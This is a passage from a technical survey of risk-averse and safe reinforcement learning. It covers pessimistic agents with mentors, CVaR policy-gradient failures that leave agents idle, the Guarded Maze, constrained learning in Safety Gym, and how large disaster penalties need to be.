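Older work on robust planning also prepares for the worst among several models, but it usually assumes that the agent knows every transition probability to within some tolerance. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that an agent could only learn this much by visiting every failure state that it is supposed to avoid. Their agent instead begins with a countable list of possible worlds, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities as it observes the results of its actions. It ranks the worlds by current probability and keeps the most likely ones until together they cover more than a fraction ρ of its belief. It then follows the policy with the highest expected return in the worst of these worlds. (The paper writes β for ρ.)

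In the yard, a robot with ρ = 0.99 keeps only the two most likely models, which cover 99.2% of its belief. The worst mean return from crossing is then 7, so the robot crosses. With ρ = 0.995, it also keeps the 20% model and takes the long route. Three more clean crossings would rule that model out, but the robot's caution prevents it from ever making them.

Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, either a human or an existing policy known to be safe, who can act on the agent's behalf. At each step, the agent draws one possible world and one possible mentor policy at random from its beliefs and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. The agent lets the mentor act if this amount exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible in this setup. In the yard, the robot will usually draw the model without vehicles,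 in which a mentor who crosses earns 10 rather than 5.2, so it sometimes hands over control. Once the mentor has made three clean crossings, the robot crosses on its own.

The paper proves that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor and that the probability of the agent handing control to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5, while the agent comes to choose the better action more than half the time.

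Under their main safety theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause an event that has never happened, even if nobody can define the event or would recognise it. The reason is that the agent can also consider a twin of the true world that is identical until the event occurs and pays zero reward forever afterwards. Until the event happens, no observation can distinguish the twin from the true world, so the agent's belief in the twin relative to the true world doesn't change. If ρ is high enough to keep the twin in the set, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore picks something else or, if every option is worth zero, lets the mentor act.

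In symbols, the probability that the agent ever causes the event first is at most

(1 − ρ) / w_E

where w_E is the prior probability of the twin. This can demand extreme pessimism. If the twin starts with a probability of one in a million, the bound reaches 1% only when ρ is 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a period in which the mentor takes every action, which would raise the probability of the true world and of its twin.

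The theorem also requires the true world to be on the agent's list, and it protects only against first occurrences. If a vehicle has already hit the robot once, the theorem does not rule out a second crash. It applies equally to harmless novelties, which the agent leaves to the mentor. True rewards are assumed to be always positive, so once the mentor tries a harmless novelty, the reward rules out the otherwise identical world in which that novelty brings zero reward. The agent can then repeat it. The agent is also an idealisation, because the calculations are intractable for any rich list of worlds.

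Without the mentor, the agent would follow the policy with the best worst-case value and learn only from what it encountered while doing so. If every action had a worst-case value of zero, they would all tie, and the definition breaks ties arbitrarily. The agent might then stand still or cause the disaster, since its objective would give it no reason to prefer either.

### Why an agent cannot safely try everything

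Instead of relying on a mentor, the agent could explore until it knew its surroundings. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that thorough exploration eventually destroys or incapacitates the agent. They study asymptotically optimal agents, whose expected future reward approaches the best achievable from their current position in any computable environment. Even an agent stuck in a pit meets this standard if no policy could do better from there.

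The paper assumes that the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, for any event, an asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated".

The proof first shows that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it stops trying some course of action, such as driving over a ledge. Some computable environment is consistent with everything the agent has seen so far but would give the maximum reward forever after one more attempt. The agent must be optimal in that environment too, so it can't stop trying that course of action permanently. If each attempt carries a 0.1% chance of destruction, the agent's chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is about 0.7%.

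The three best-known designs with this guarantee all end this way, even in environments with a heaven. One is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a possible world at random from its beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. However, the theorem gives no estimate of how soon disaster comes, and "incapacitated" covers some harmless cases. Cohen and colleagues point out, for example, that a chess program has lost nothing if it cannot destroy itself.

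Anyone who wants both safety and optimality must therefore relax one of the requirements. Much reinforcement-learning theory assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other, so no mistake is permanent. A designer can also rule out some environments in advance or accept a lower standard than optimality. The theorem doesn't apply to a risk-averse agent that refuses to explore, because that agent gives up the guarantee of optimality and may never find a better way to do its task.

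An agent that simply maximises its expected reward may also lose the guarantee. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 50% chance to this switch never happening. At the start, trying the second action once is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying and will never discover a switch at step 101.

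Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor and hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, and handed over control on only about 7% of steps. When it acts for itself, Mentee maximises expected reward without pessimism, so it can still walk into a trap it has wrongly judged safe.

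### Caution that fades as data accumulate

The pessimism of Cohen and Hutter's agent depends on which models remain in its set, so it can change abruptly when one drops out. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, use a smoother rule. They calculate the average return under each candidate model and then apply CVaR to the spread of these averages, weighted by the agent's current beliefs:

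V(s) = CVaR_α over θ of { r_θ + γ · E_θ[V(s′)] }

Here θ is a candidate model, r_θ is the reward it predicts for the chosen action and s′ is the next state. The agent treats known randomness neutrally, by averaging over it, and is cautious only about its ignorance. (Wang and Zhou number their risk levels the other way round, so their 0.9 is α = 10% here.)

The gap between this cautious value and the true value provably shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. With α = 10% and a single decision, the cautious value is typically about 1.75 standard errors below the estimated mean. In the table, vehicles hit the robot in 5% of recorded crossings, and the robot knows the odds on the long route.

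| Recorded crossings | Yard, Bayesian, α = 10% | Choice | Yard, fixed CVaR, α = 10% | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 | Long route | −20 | Dock |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | Yard | −20 | Dock |
| 10,000 | 6.8 | Yard | −20 | Dock |

With a fixed CVaR level on the return, the robot stays in the dock however much it learns, because more data don't make vehicles rarer. With the Bayesian rule, it starts crossing the yard after about 160 recorded trips and from then on crashes in one of every twenty crossings. A designer worried about both known and unknown dangers would have to apply a risk measure to each.

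The caution fades only for actions that someone has tried. Wang and Zhou's proof assumes that the number of observations of each action under study grows in proportion to the total number of observations. Their learning algorithm encourages some exploration by estimating CVaR from a small random sample of models, which occasionally makes an unfamiliar action look attractive.

One test of the algorithm used Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice with four holes, and varied the player's chance of climbing out of a hole at each attempt. When this chance was 10%, the most cautious setting (α = 1%) lost the least reward relative to the best policy. When it was 60% or 80%, α = 20% did best, because a fall lost little reward and let the player learn how easy it was to escape. In a simpler test with ten repeated choices, the strongly pessimistic setting α = 10% had lost the least reward after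 about 50,000 rounds but the most after 200,000. Because the player can climb out of every hole in Frozen Lake, the results don't show how the method would perform with permanent traps.

### Pessimism without help

Some of this evidence supports the objection that a pessimistic agent without help is paralysed. Lavaland's robot stays put under one choice of reference point, and the yard robot with ρ = 0.995 never tests its pessimistic predictions. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments that Chris Gaskett published in 2003, in which training for the worst possible return did more harm than good.

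But the objection is too strong when the agent already has an acceptable way to do its task. The yard robot still delivers every day by the long route, for a mean return of 5.2. It loses the chance to discover that the yard is safe. If vehicles never hit it there, crossing the yard would return 4.8 more per episode than the long route. If the long route were closed, the robot would stay in its dock, because the yard's worst-case return is −2.

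Help can also come from records of other robots' crossings, or from the designer's answer about how much reward lava should give, instead of from a mentor who takes control. Where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, as in Frozen Lake, the agent can collect the evidence itself. More training on the same twenty crossings would not change the robot's policy, because avoiding the yard is already the best policy under its objective and current beliefs.

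## Experiments in which training on the worst episodes teaches an agent to stand still

An agent may also stand still because its training missed a policy that scores higher on the agent's own objective. Researchers have traced several such failures to the CVaR policy gradient, the most popular way to train an agent to optimize CVaR.

### Learning only from bad episodes

A policy gradient method trains a policy that picks its actions partly at random. It runs a batch of N episodes and then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly, so that actions from episodes with high returns become more likely. The CVaR version, which Tamar, Glassner and Mannor published in 2015, ranks the batch by return, keeps the worst αN episodes and ignores the rest. It changes the parameters in the direction

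(1/αN) · Σ (Gᵢ − q̂) · ∇ log π(episode i)

The sum runs over the kept episodes, q̂ is the α-quantile of the returns in the batch, and ∇ log π(episode i) is the direction that makes the actions of episode i more likely. No kept return exceeds q̂, so Gᵢ − q̂ is never positive. The method can therefore only make the actions in the kept episodes less likely, and it does so most strongly for episodes with returns furthest below q̂. Other actions gain probability only because the probabilities must add up to 1.

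Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that training on only the worst episodes wastes most of the data. With 400 episodes and α = 5%, the method learns from 20 episodes and discards the other 380. The discarded episodes also include the best strategies the agent has tried, since a high return can come from good behaviour as well as good luck. They call this problem "blindness to success".

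The delivery robot shows how it leads to passivity. Suppose α = 0.2 and the robot chooses only between the long route, with a CVaR of 2, and the dock, with a CVaR of 0. Early in training, it takes the long route in half of its episodes. Failed trips then make up 5% of the batch and idle days 50%, so the worst 20% contains only failed trips and idle days, and the successful trips, 45% of the batch, have no influence. Idle days are not penalised because their return equals the cutoff of 0, while failed trips count against the long route. The robot therefore takes the long route less and less often and ends up in the dock. The update would favour the long route only if the robot already took it in about 89% of episodes, the point at which successes begin to enter the worst 20%.

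### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues built a small maze to study this failure. The agent receives a reward of 16 for reaching the target and loses 1 per step, up to a total of 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and imposes a random, exponentially distributed penalty that averages 32. A longer path avoids the zone. The expected penalty for crossing is 0.2 × 32 = 6.4, which is less than the penalty for the longer path's extra steps, so the short path has the higher mean return. But in the worst 5% of crossings the guard's penalty averages about 76, so at α = 5% the long path is best.

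Each agent trained for 250 updates with 400 episodes per update. The test results were:

| Method | Mean return | CVaR, α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| Distributional CVaR method | −32 | −32 |
| Repaired CVaR policy gradient | 2 | −7 |

The standard CVaR agent met neither the guard nor the target, and its score of −32 is the full step penalty. It was right to avoid the short path, which scores −63 on its objective, but the long path would have scored about −7. The distributional method comes from a different family of algorithms, which learn a distribution of returns for each action. It got the same result, so the problem is not limited to policy gradients.

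At the start of training, the standard agent reached the target by the short path in about 70% of episodes and by the long path in about 10%. As the updates discouraged the short path, the share of long-path episodes rose to as much as 50% around the fifteenth batch. None of these episodes ranked among the worst 5%, so the agent never learned to prefer the long path.

After about ten updates, every kept episode in most batches had a return of exactly −32. The cutoff q̂ was also −32, so every factor Gᵢ − q̂ was zero, which made the update zero. By the thirtieth batch, as many as 90% of episodes reached neither the guard nor the target.

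Greenberg and colleagues prove that an agent in this position is very unlikely to recover. Let b be the width of the flat tail, meaning that the worst fraction b of the policy's returns are all equal, and let b be larger than α. The probability that the agent escapes within n updates is at most

n · exp(−2N(b − α)²)

With b = 25%, α = 5% and N = 400, the agent's chance of escaping within a million updates is less than one in ten million. It escapes only if at least 95% of the episodes in a batch beat the flat tail, and the expected share is 75%. Any other batch leaves the policy unchanged, so the odds are the same for the next batch. Collecting more episodes per batch makes escape even less likely, because the share in a larger batch tends to be closer to 75%.

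The theorem does not account for momentum, a feature of the training software that moves each update partly in the direction of earlier ones. In the maze, momentum was too weak to get the agent unstuck. Starting from a trained risk-neutral policy did not help either, because that policy takes the short path.

### Tightening the risk level and oversampling danger

CeSoR, the fix that Greenberg and colleagues propose, starts with risk-neutral training. The risk level begins at 1, so every episode counts, and falls steadily to its target over the first 80% of training. In the maze, it is about 0.53 after 100 updates and reaches 0.05 after 200. While the risk level is high, the agent can still learn from successful episodes even if the worst episodes all have the same return.

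Meanwhile, a separate sampler makes dangerous conditions more common. It requires a designer who can control some of the training conditions, such as how often the guard appears and how much he charges. The procedure for each batch is:

1. Run 20% of the episodes under the real conditions and the rest under altered ones.
2. Pick out the episodes with the lowest returns.
3. Shift the altered conditions towards those that prevailed in these episodes.
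4. Weight each episode by how likely its conditions are in reality, relative to the altered version.

If the sampler could draw episodes directly from the worst fraction α, the variance of the estimated update would fall by at least a factor of 1/α, which is 20 at α = 5%. This would make up for the discarded data.

With gradual tightening of the risk level alone, the agent learns from long-path episodes but settles on the short path, which has the higher mean return, while it is still nearly risk-neutral. By the time the risk level is strict enough to discourage the short path, the agent no longer tries the long one. With the sampler alone, the worst 5% still consists of episodes that return −32, and the agent gets stuck as before. With both, the agent learns from its successes and meets the guard often enough to learn how low the short path's return can be.

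Exact weights would cancel the effect of the extra danger on the average update. But the paper limits the weights to between 1/5 and 5, which can give the highest tolls more influence than they would naturally have. These limits therefore probably explain part of the sampler's contribution to caution.

In a driving simulation, the agent had to follow an erratic leading car closely for 30 seconds without hitting it. The leader chose a new action 20 times per episode and braked hard with probability 0.2% each time, so about 4% of episodes contained an emergency stop. At α = 1%, CeSoR's tail cost was 28% lower than the other agents'. It kept a safer distance than the risk-neutral agent, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided all of the rare accidents. The standard CVaR agent stayed too far behind the leader, and its CVaR was worse than the risk-neutral agent's.

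Another test asked the agent to manage computer servers, with a penalty for each server it ran and for the time users waited. Demand peaked suddenly about once every 72 one-hour episodes. The risk-neutral agent kept 4 servers running by default, while CeSoR kept 5 and added more during a peak. The standard CVaR agent ran 8 at all times. In the worst 1% of episodes, CeSoR's average penalty was 17% below the standard agent's and 44% below the risk-neutral agent's. Across all episodes, its average penalty was 33% below the standard agent's and only 7% above the risk-neutral agent's.

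### Repairs that need less control over the environment

Few designers can choose how often disasters happen during training, except in a simulator. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, start from the observation that many tasks call for caution only in some states. A driver on an empty motorway, for example, can drive much as a risk-neutral driver would. They build the policy as a mixture:

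π(a|s) = w(s) · π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) · πⁿ(a|s)

Here πⁿ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable policy, and w(s) is the probability of using π′ in state s. The CVaR gradient trains π′ and w. πⁿ usually learns from a store of all past episodes, including the successful ones that the CVaR gradient ignores, and it keeps leading the agent to places with high rewards.

They tested the mixture on two simulated walking robots, one with two legs and one with four. The robots earned reward for moving away from the starting point in either direction, but the reward became very noisy beyond a distance of 3 on one side. The best policy for CVaR is to walk the other way. At α = 0.2, agents trained with the standard method always finished close to where they started, whereas the mixture agents walked away from the noisy side. In an easier task, balancing a pole on a cart, the standard method also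 found a good cautious policy.

In the driving simulation, this time at α = 5%, CeSoR did slightly better than the mixture, which had no control over the leading car. The mixture is also weak when the cautious and risk-neutral policies disagree in many states. When Mead and colleagues tested it on a version of the lunar lander in which the risky right-hand side also gave an average bonus of 70, it converged to the risk-neutral policy.

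Their own method, Return Capping, keeps every episode and trains on the capped return min(G, C) described earlier. For the delivery robot at α = 0.2, the right cap is 6. With that cap, the long route averages 5.2, the yard 3.2 and the dock 0. Each additional trip by the long route therefore raises the score, and the barrier at 89% disappears.

The designer doesn't know the right cap in advance, so the method estimates it from the α-quantile of recent batches. It never lets the cap fall below a minimum, which Mead and colleagues suggest setting slightly above the score for doing nothing. The size of that margin can matter. In the delivery task, the long route beats the dock only if the minimum is above about 0.22, because the capped value of the successful trips has to outweigh the failures.

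Mead and colleagues also made the Guarded Maze harder by removing the limit of 32 on the total penalty for steps. An agent that never reaches the goal now gets a return of about −160, while the short path has a CVaR of about −54. They ran each method six times. One of the methods was a stronger version of the standard method, based on PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm.

| Method | Long path | Short path | Never reached the target |
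|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| PPO version | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return Capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

These repeated runs strengthen the original finding, since Greenberg and colleagues based their confidence intervals on variation between episodes rather than between training runs. They also make the failure more obvious, because standing still is by far the worst of the three policies here under the agent's own objective, whereas in the original maze it scored better than the short path.

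In a smaller maze, the stronger PPO version consistently found the best path, though it needed about twice as many steps as Return Capping. In a road navigation task at α = 5%, it nearly matched Return Capping in six of eight runs but never learned to reach the destination in the other two. On the lunar lander, it landed on the safe side but became very conservative and stopped improving.

Return Capping is sensitive to the minimum cap. In both mazes, a high minimum led the agent to take the short path, and a low one worked best. On the lunar lander, the minimum based on a conservative policy did not work reliably, so Mead and colleagues had to use the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy instead, which took another 400,000 training steps.

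Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, add a second training signal that directly raises all the quantiles below α, whose average is the CVaR. An agent can learn quantiles step by step from all its data, much as in ordinary reinforcement learning, so the policy again learns from good episodes. In theory, the addition leaves the objective unchanged. They report large improvements over the standard method and consistently better results than the other methods they tested.

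Jeong and Hong (2026), in *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping*, study a simpler problem, in which the agent only decides when to stop, such as when to exercise a financial option. The agent's choice doesn't affect the price, so one recorded price path shows what stopping at every other moment would have paid. Their method learns from all these alternatives and, like CeSoR, starts risk-neutral and gradually tightens the risk level. Across 24 option problems, it had the highest average CVaR of the CVaR methods they tested. A delivery robot can't learn this way, because a day in the dock doesn't show what would have happened on the road.

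### Telling a failed optimiser from a cautious objective

In the Guarded Maze, the optimiser caused the passivity, because the long path scores far higher than standing still under the objective. In the betting game described earlier, by contrast, refusing every bet is the best policy under dynamic CVaR. Mead and colleagues used the standard method to train an agent on static CVaR at α = 0.2 in that game, and it also ended up betting almost nothing, although modest bets score higher under that objective. Betting little or nothing therefore does not show whether an agent has failed to learn.

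An experimenter can settle this by comparing idle and active policies on the training objective, using the same α and fresh test episodes. The active policies may come from a simple hand-written rule, a different training method or an ordinary risk-neutral agent. In the driving simulation, the risk-neutral agent was enough to expose the failure. The test needs many episodes when α is small, because at α = 1% only ten of every thousand episodes fall in the tail.

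For a small task, the experimenter can compute the best policy directly. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) presents algorithms that do this for static CVaR at many risk levels at once, and demonstrates them on a grid where a robot must cross rough terrain safely without wasting fuel. For a larger task, the experimenter could run the same check on a scaled-down copy, provided the copy keeps the trade-off between danger and reward.

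Repeating the training with different random seeds also helps show whether an agent stands still because that is the best policy or because training failed. The PPO version's six runs in the maze ended in three different kinds of behaviour under one objective, so most of them must have fallen short of the best policy. Training logs can show a flat tail or a batch whose successful episodes were left out of the update, but they can't prove that training failed, because returns are just as flat when staying in the dock is the best policy.

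One active policy with a higher CVaR than the learned passive policy proves that training failed to find the optimum. Failing to find such a policy is weaker evidence that passivity is optimal under the objective, because the optimisers that produced the alternatives may have missed the same active policies.

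## Experiments on safe exploration, in simulation and on robots

Safe exploration means learning without accidents. The agents in the Guarded Maze ran into the guard hundreds of times before they settled on a policy. This did no harm in simulation, but a physical robot learning the same way would have had hundreds of accidents.

In their 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning, Javier García and Fernando Fernández sorted methods by what they change. Some change the objective by penalising variance, optimising for the worst case or adding constraints. Others keep the objective and change how the agent explores by giving it prior knowledge, demonstrations or a teacher, or by steering it away from states that look risky. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues later used this taxonomy to classify 72 papers published between 2017 and 2022.

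*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists risk-sensitive objectives among the possible remedies for unsafe exploration. Amodei and colleagues hoped these objectives would prevent rare catastrophes better than maximizing average return. They thought it should be possible in principle to use them with deep neural networks, for example by modifying the policy gradient, but nobody had yet tested this. Researchers have since tried it and found that the standard version has a problem called "blindness to success", in which training only on the worst episodes can make the agent overlook successful strategies.

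Optimizing a risk measure on returns also has a different goal from safe exploration. The CVaR of a policy describes the episodes the policy produces, so it concerns accidents after training rather than during it. An algorithm can crash a robot thousands of times before it finds the policy with the best CVaR. CeSoR, the repaired method in the Guarded Maze, even makes dangerous conditions more common during training.

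Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured safety both during training and at the end of it. They trained a simulated running robot under a speed limit of 152, half the average speed of an unconstrained expert. After a million steps, a standard method called PPO-Lagrangian averaged 151, which met the limit, but it broke the limit in 108 of about 1,000 training episodes. Their method averaged 144 and earned about the same return, with fewer than two violations per 100 episodes.

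### A price that adjusts itself

PPO-Lagrangian is an example of constrained learning, which puts a limit d on the average of a separate cost signal C, as in the reservoir example. The usual technique turns the limit into an adjustable price μ on cost. The agent maximises

E[G] − μ · (E[C] − d)

and after each round of training the algorithm updates the price with a small step size η:

μ ← max(0, μ + η · (E[C] − d))

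The designer chooses how much harm to tolerate, and the algorithm finds the penalty that keeps the agent within that limit. It raises the penalty while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it while the agent is below it.

Suppose the delivery robot's reward counts only successful deliveries, and a separate cost signal adds 1 for each collision in the yard. Crossing the yard then has a mean return of 9.5 and an average cost of 0.05, while the long route returns 5.4 at no cost. With a limit of 0.02 on average cost, the best policy crosses the yard on 40% of days and takes the long route on the others. The corresponding Lagrange multiplier is μ = 82, at which both routes score the same. If the long route is closed, the robot still crosses on 40% of days and parks on the rest. The constraint therefore limits how often the robot crosses, and forbids crossing altogether only when the limit is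 zero, whereas the CVaR objective on returns switched from crossing to parking all at once.

An average limit does not distinguish many small harms from a few large ones. Researchers have therefore also limited the CVaR of the cost, here the average over the *most* costly fraction α of episodes:

maximise E[G] subject to CVaR_α(C) ≤ d

For the delivery robot at α = 10%, all collisions fall in the worst tenth of episodes. The same limit of 0.02 lets the robot cross on only 4% of days, a tenth as often as before.

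Worst-case soft actor-critic, which Qisong Yang, Thiago Simão and colleagues published in 2021, trains agents under such a limit. It treats the future cost as normally distributed, which gives a simple formula:

CVaR_α(C) = mean + [φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α] · standard deviation

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. At α = 10%, the agent must keep the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations below the limit. Zhang and Sjölund (2023), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-free Policy via Convex Optimization*, use the same approach but print the factor as φ(α)/Φ(α). That gives 0.74 at α = 10%, less than half the correct value.

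Costs from rare accidents do not follow a normal distribution, so even the correct formula can understate their CVaR. If a collision has a cost of 1 and occurs in 5% of episodes, the cost per episode has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.22. At α = 5%, the formula gives a CVaR of 0.50, but the true value is 1 because every episode in the worst 5% contains a collision.

Zhang and Sjölund tested their method on two simulated water tanks, one draining into the other. The agent had to hold the lower tank at a target level without letting the upper one rise above 10 cm. With α = 10%, it kept the upper tank further below this limit than with α = 50% and ended slightly further from its target, which is mild and useful caution. The cost signal is less reassuring, because low water at one time can offset an overflow at another. The cost equals the upper tank's level minus 10 cm, so it is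 negative whenever the level is below 10 cm.

### Meeting the limit without doing the task

Safety Gym, which Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released at OpenAI in 2019, is a set of simulated tasks that report reward and cost separately. In one task, a simple robot must reach a series of goals while avoiding hazardous areas. In another, it must press the right buttons while avoiding wrong buttons, hazards and moving objects. The robot also earns reward for progress towards its target, so a return near zero means it made almost no progress.

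*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) compared four constrained methods on these tasks, with a cost limit of 10 per episode. The table gives the return at the end of training and the average cost per 1,000 steps (the usual episode length) over all of training.

| Method | Goals: return | Goals: cost | Buttons: return | Buttons: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
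| CPO | 6.25 | 16.1 | 0.91 | 16.4 |
| CRPO | 7.49 | 15.8 | 1.47 | 15.8 |
| TRPO-PID | 2.96 | 10.9 | 0.15 | 11.3 |
| SauteRL | 3.63 | 10.8 | −1.45 | 10.9 |

CPO and CRPO build the cost limit into each policy update. TRPO-PID adjusts a penalty on cost, much as described above, and SauteRL gives the agent its remaining cost budget as an input. TRPO-PID and SauteRL came close to the limit, but they earned only about half as much reward as the others on the goal task and made no progress on the button task. A ranking by cost alone would have put them first, but a robot that never moved could have done about as well on that measure.

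PPO-Lagrangian gave a starker example in a car-racing simulation used by Ma and colleagues, where each skid counted as a cost and the limit was zero. After a million steps, the agent no longer skidded, but it made no progress either. Its return was −3.2, below the 3.9 of a car driven at random. Ma and colleagues' own method had a return of 21.7 with an average cost of 0.4, and a third method, FOCOPS, had a return of 23.4 with a cost of 0.8, so neither strictly met the limit.

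The agent skidded in about 101 episodes during its first 200,000 steps. It did not skid in the remaining 800,000 steps, but its return did not improve. The reason may be how the penalty weight is updated. When d is zero, E[C] − d can never be negative, so every skid can raise the weight and nothing can lower it. A car that drove slowly without skidding would presumably obey the limit and earn more, so the lack of improvement looks like a failure of training rather than a consequence of the objective.

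### What early accidents teach

Mani and colleagues examined this kind of failure in a small grid world. The agent had to cross an island to reach a goal, and stepping into the water ended the episode with a penalty. Each episode used one of four maps, so the agent could not just memorise one route. The agent trained with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action with a neural network.

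The agent explored at first and fell into the water. It then learned low values for nearly every action in every square, including squares well away from the shore. It ended up stepping back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the episode timed out after 100 steps, and did not reliably reach the goal. Its objective was to maximise average return, with no risk aversion, and its passivity came from overestimating the danger.

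When the researchers told the agent how far each square was from the nearest water, it learned to reach the goal. The reward and penalty were unchanged, but the agent could now tell which squares were dangerous. Since this information is rarely available, Mani and colleagues trained a second network on all of the agent's past experience to predict how many steps the agent is from an accident. The agent receives this prediction as part of its observation.

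The addition reduced both harm and passivity in most tests. TRPO-PID's return rose from 2.96 to 7.31 on the goal task and from 0.15 to 1.38 on the button task, with a slightly lower cost on both. In a driving simulation, CPO's success rate rose from 9% to 47%, while its total cost during training fell from 2,715 to 1,997. The success rates varied widely across the five training runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The method also mistakes the start of a long, irreversible path to disaster for a safe state.

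Mani and colleagues varied the starting penalty for unsafe behavior in one algorithm and the limit on unsafe behavior in another, on a simulated hand that turns a pen and on a walking robot. As they gave safety more priority, all the agents had fewer failures during training but did worse at the task. For a given number of failures, agents with the extra input did better at the task than agents without it.

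Ma and colleagues let caution fade with experience instead. Their agent learns a model of its environment and plans with inflated costs:

planned cost = c(s, a) + κ · u(s, a)

where c is the predicted cost, u measures the model's uncertainty about action a in state s, and κ sets the degree of caution. For small environments, they prove that a large enough penalty keeps every policy within the limit throughout training, with high probability. The required penalty is

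u(s, a) = √[ |S| / (8n) · ln(4K|S||A| / δ) ]

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, n is how often the agent has tried the action in that state, K is the number of training rounds and δ is the allowed chance of failure. In their 8 × 8 grid, assuming four moves per square and δ = 5%, u stays above 1 until the agent has tried each move in each square more than 100 times. The experiment collected an average of about 59 samples per move, and no single step could cost more than 1. An agent that took the guarantee literally might find no permissible policy at all, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

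In practice, they use a smaller penalty, raising κ when the real cost exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. In 100 random grids, the adaptive agent never exceeded the limit and earned close to the best possible return. Agents with a fixed κ had more violations and earned less. In the running and racing tasks, fixing κ at 10 prevented the agent from learning.

Because the cost limit in the racing task is zero, neither κ nor the Lagrange multiplier in PPO-Lagrangian can fall. But κ scales the model's uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent gathers data, while the Lagrange multiplier scales the cost itself. This may be why the car trained with κ learned to drive and the one trained with PPO-Lagrangian did not. The adaptive agent still skidded in about 93 of its 200 training episodes, so the guarantee for small grids did not carry over to learning from camera images.

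### How large a penalty should be

Many designers simply put a large negative reward on disaster. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, asked how large it has to be, for tasks in which an accident ends the episode. Their "Minmax penalty" is

min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D/C }

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. D is the longest average time to finish among all policies that eventually finish. C, the controllability, is 1 when actions fully determine the outcome and approaches 0 as the outcome depends more on chance. If rewards range from −0.1 to 1, D is 20 steps and C is 0.5, the penalty is (−0.1 − 1) × 20/0.5 = −44.

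The paper proves that with any harsher penalty, the policy with the highest average return also minimises the probability of an accident. It also claims that no milder penalty is enough, but one of its own examples contradicts this, because a milder penalty produced safe policies too.

This theory assumes that never finishing has an infinitely bad return, so an excessive penalty does not make the best policy passive. The delivery robot, however, can stay in its dock for a return of 0. If the designer sets a penalty of 100 for a crash in the yard and 2 for getting stuck on the long route, even a risk-neutral robot takes the long route. If the designer, out of caution, sets both penalties to 200, the robot stays in the dock. Penalties can make a robot careful rather than idle when they reflect how bad each failure is, instead of being huge for every failure.

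Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties between 0 and −5 in a grid with lava, where a quarter of the agent's moves were replaced with random ones. The agent remained unsafe with small penalties and learned slowly with large ones. Their algorithm estimates the penalty from the lowest and highest values the agent has seen so far, and this estimate balanced safety and learning speed well. The estimated penalty grew as the agent's moves became more random.

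Nangue Tasse and colleagues also made the Safety Gym goal task harder by ending the episode at the first collision. An ordinary agent and two constrained agents with a cost limit of zero all earned high returns but kept colliding. The agent with the learned penalty collided far less often and earned less. The researchers describe its policies as very risk-averse, but its recorded paths still led to the goal, so it had not given up on the task. A cost limit of zero therefore does not always make an agent passive, and in this test it did not make the agents safe.

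### Bold training for a cautious policy

An agent that avoids risk too strongly while learning may never find a careful policy. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, therefore combine a cautious objective, high CVaR, with optimistic estimates of the returns from actions the agent has rarely tried, so that it explores them.

For each action, the agent estimates F(x), the probability that the return will be x or less. It then lowers the whole curve:

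F̃(x) = max{ 0, F(x) − c/√n }

where n is the number of times it has tried the action and c sets the degree of optimism. This moves a fraction c/√n of the probability from the worst outcomes to the best possible one. In effect, the agent skips the worst c/√n of outcomes and averages the next fraction α. With c = 1 and α = 25%, an action tried 25 times gets the average of the outcomes between the 20th and 45th percentiles. After 10,000 tries, the agent skips only the worst 1%.

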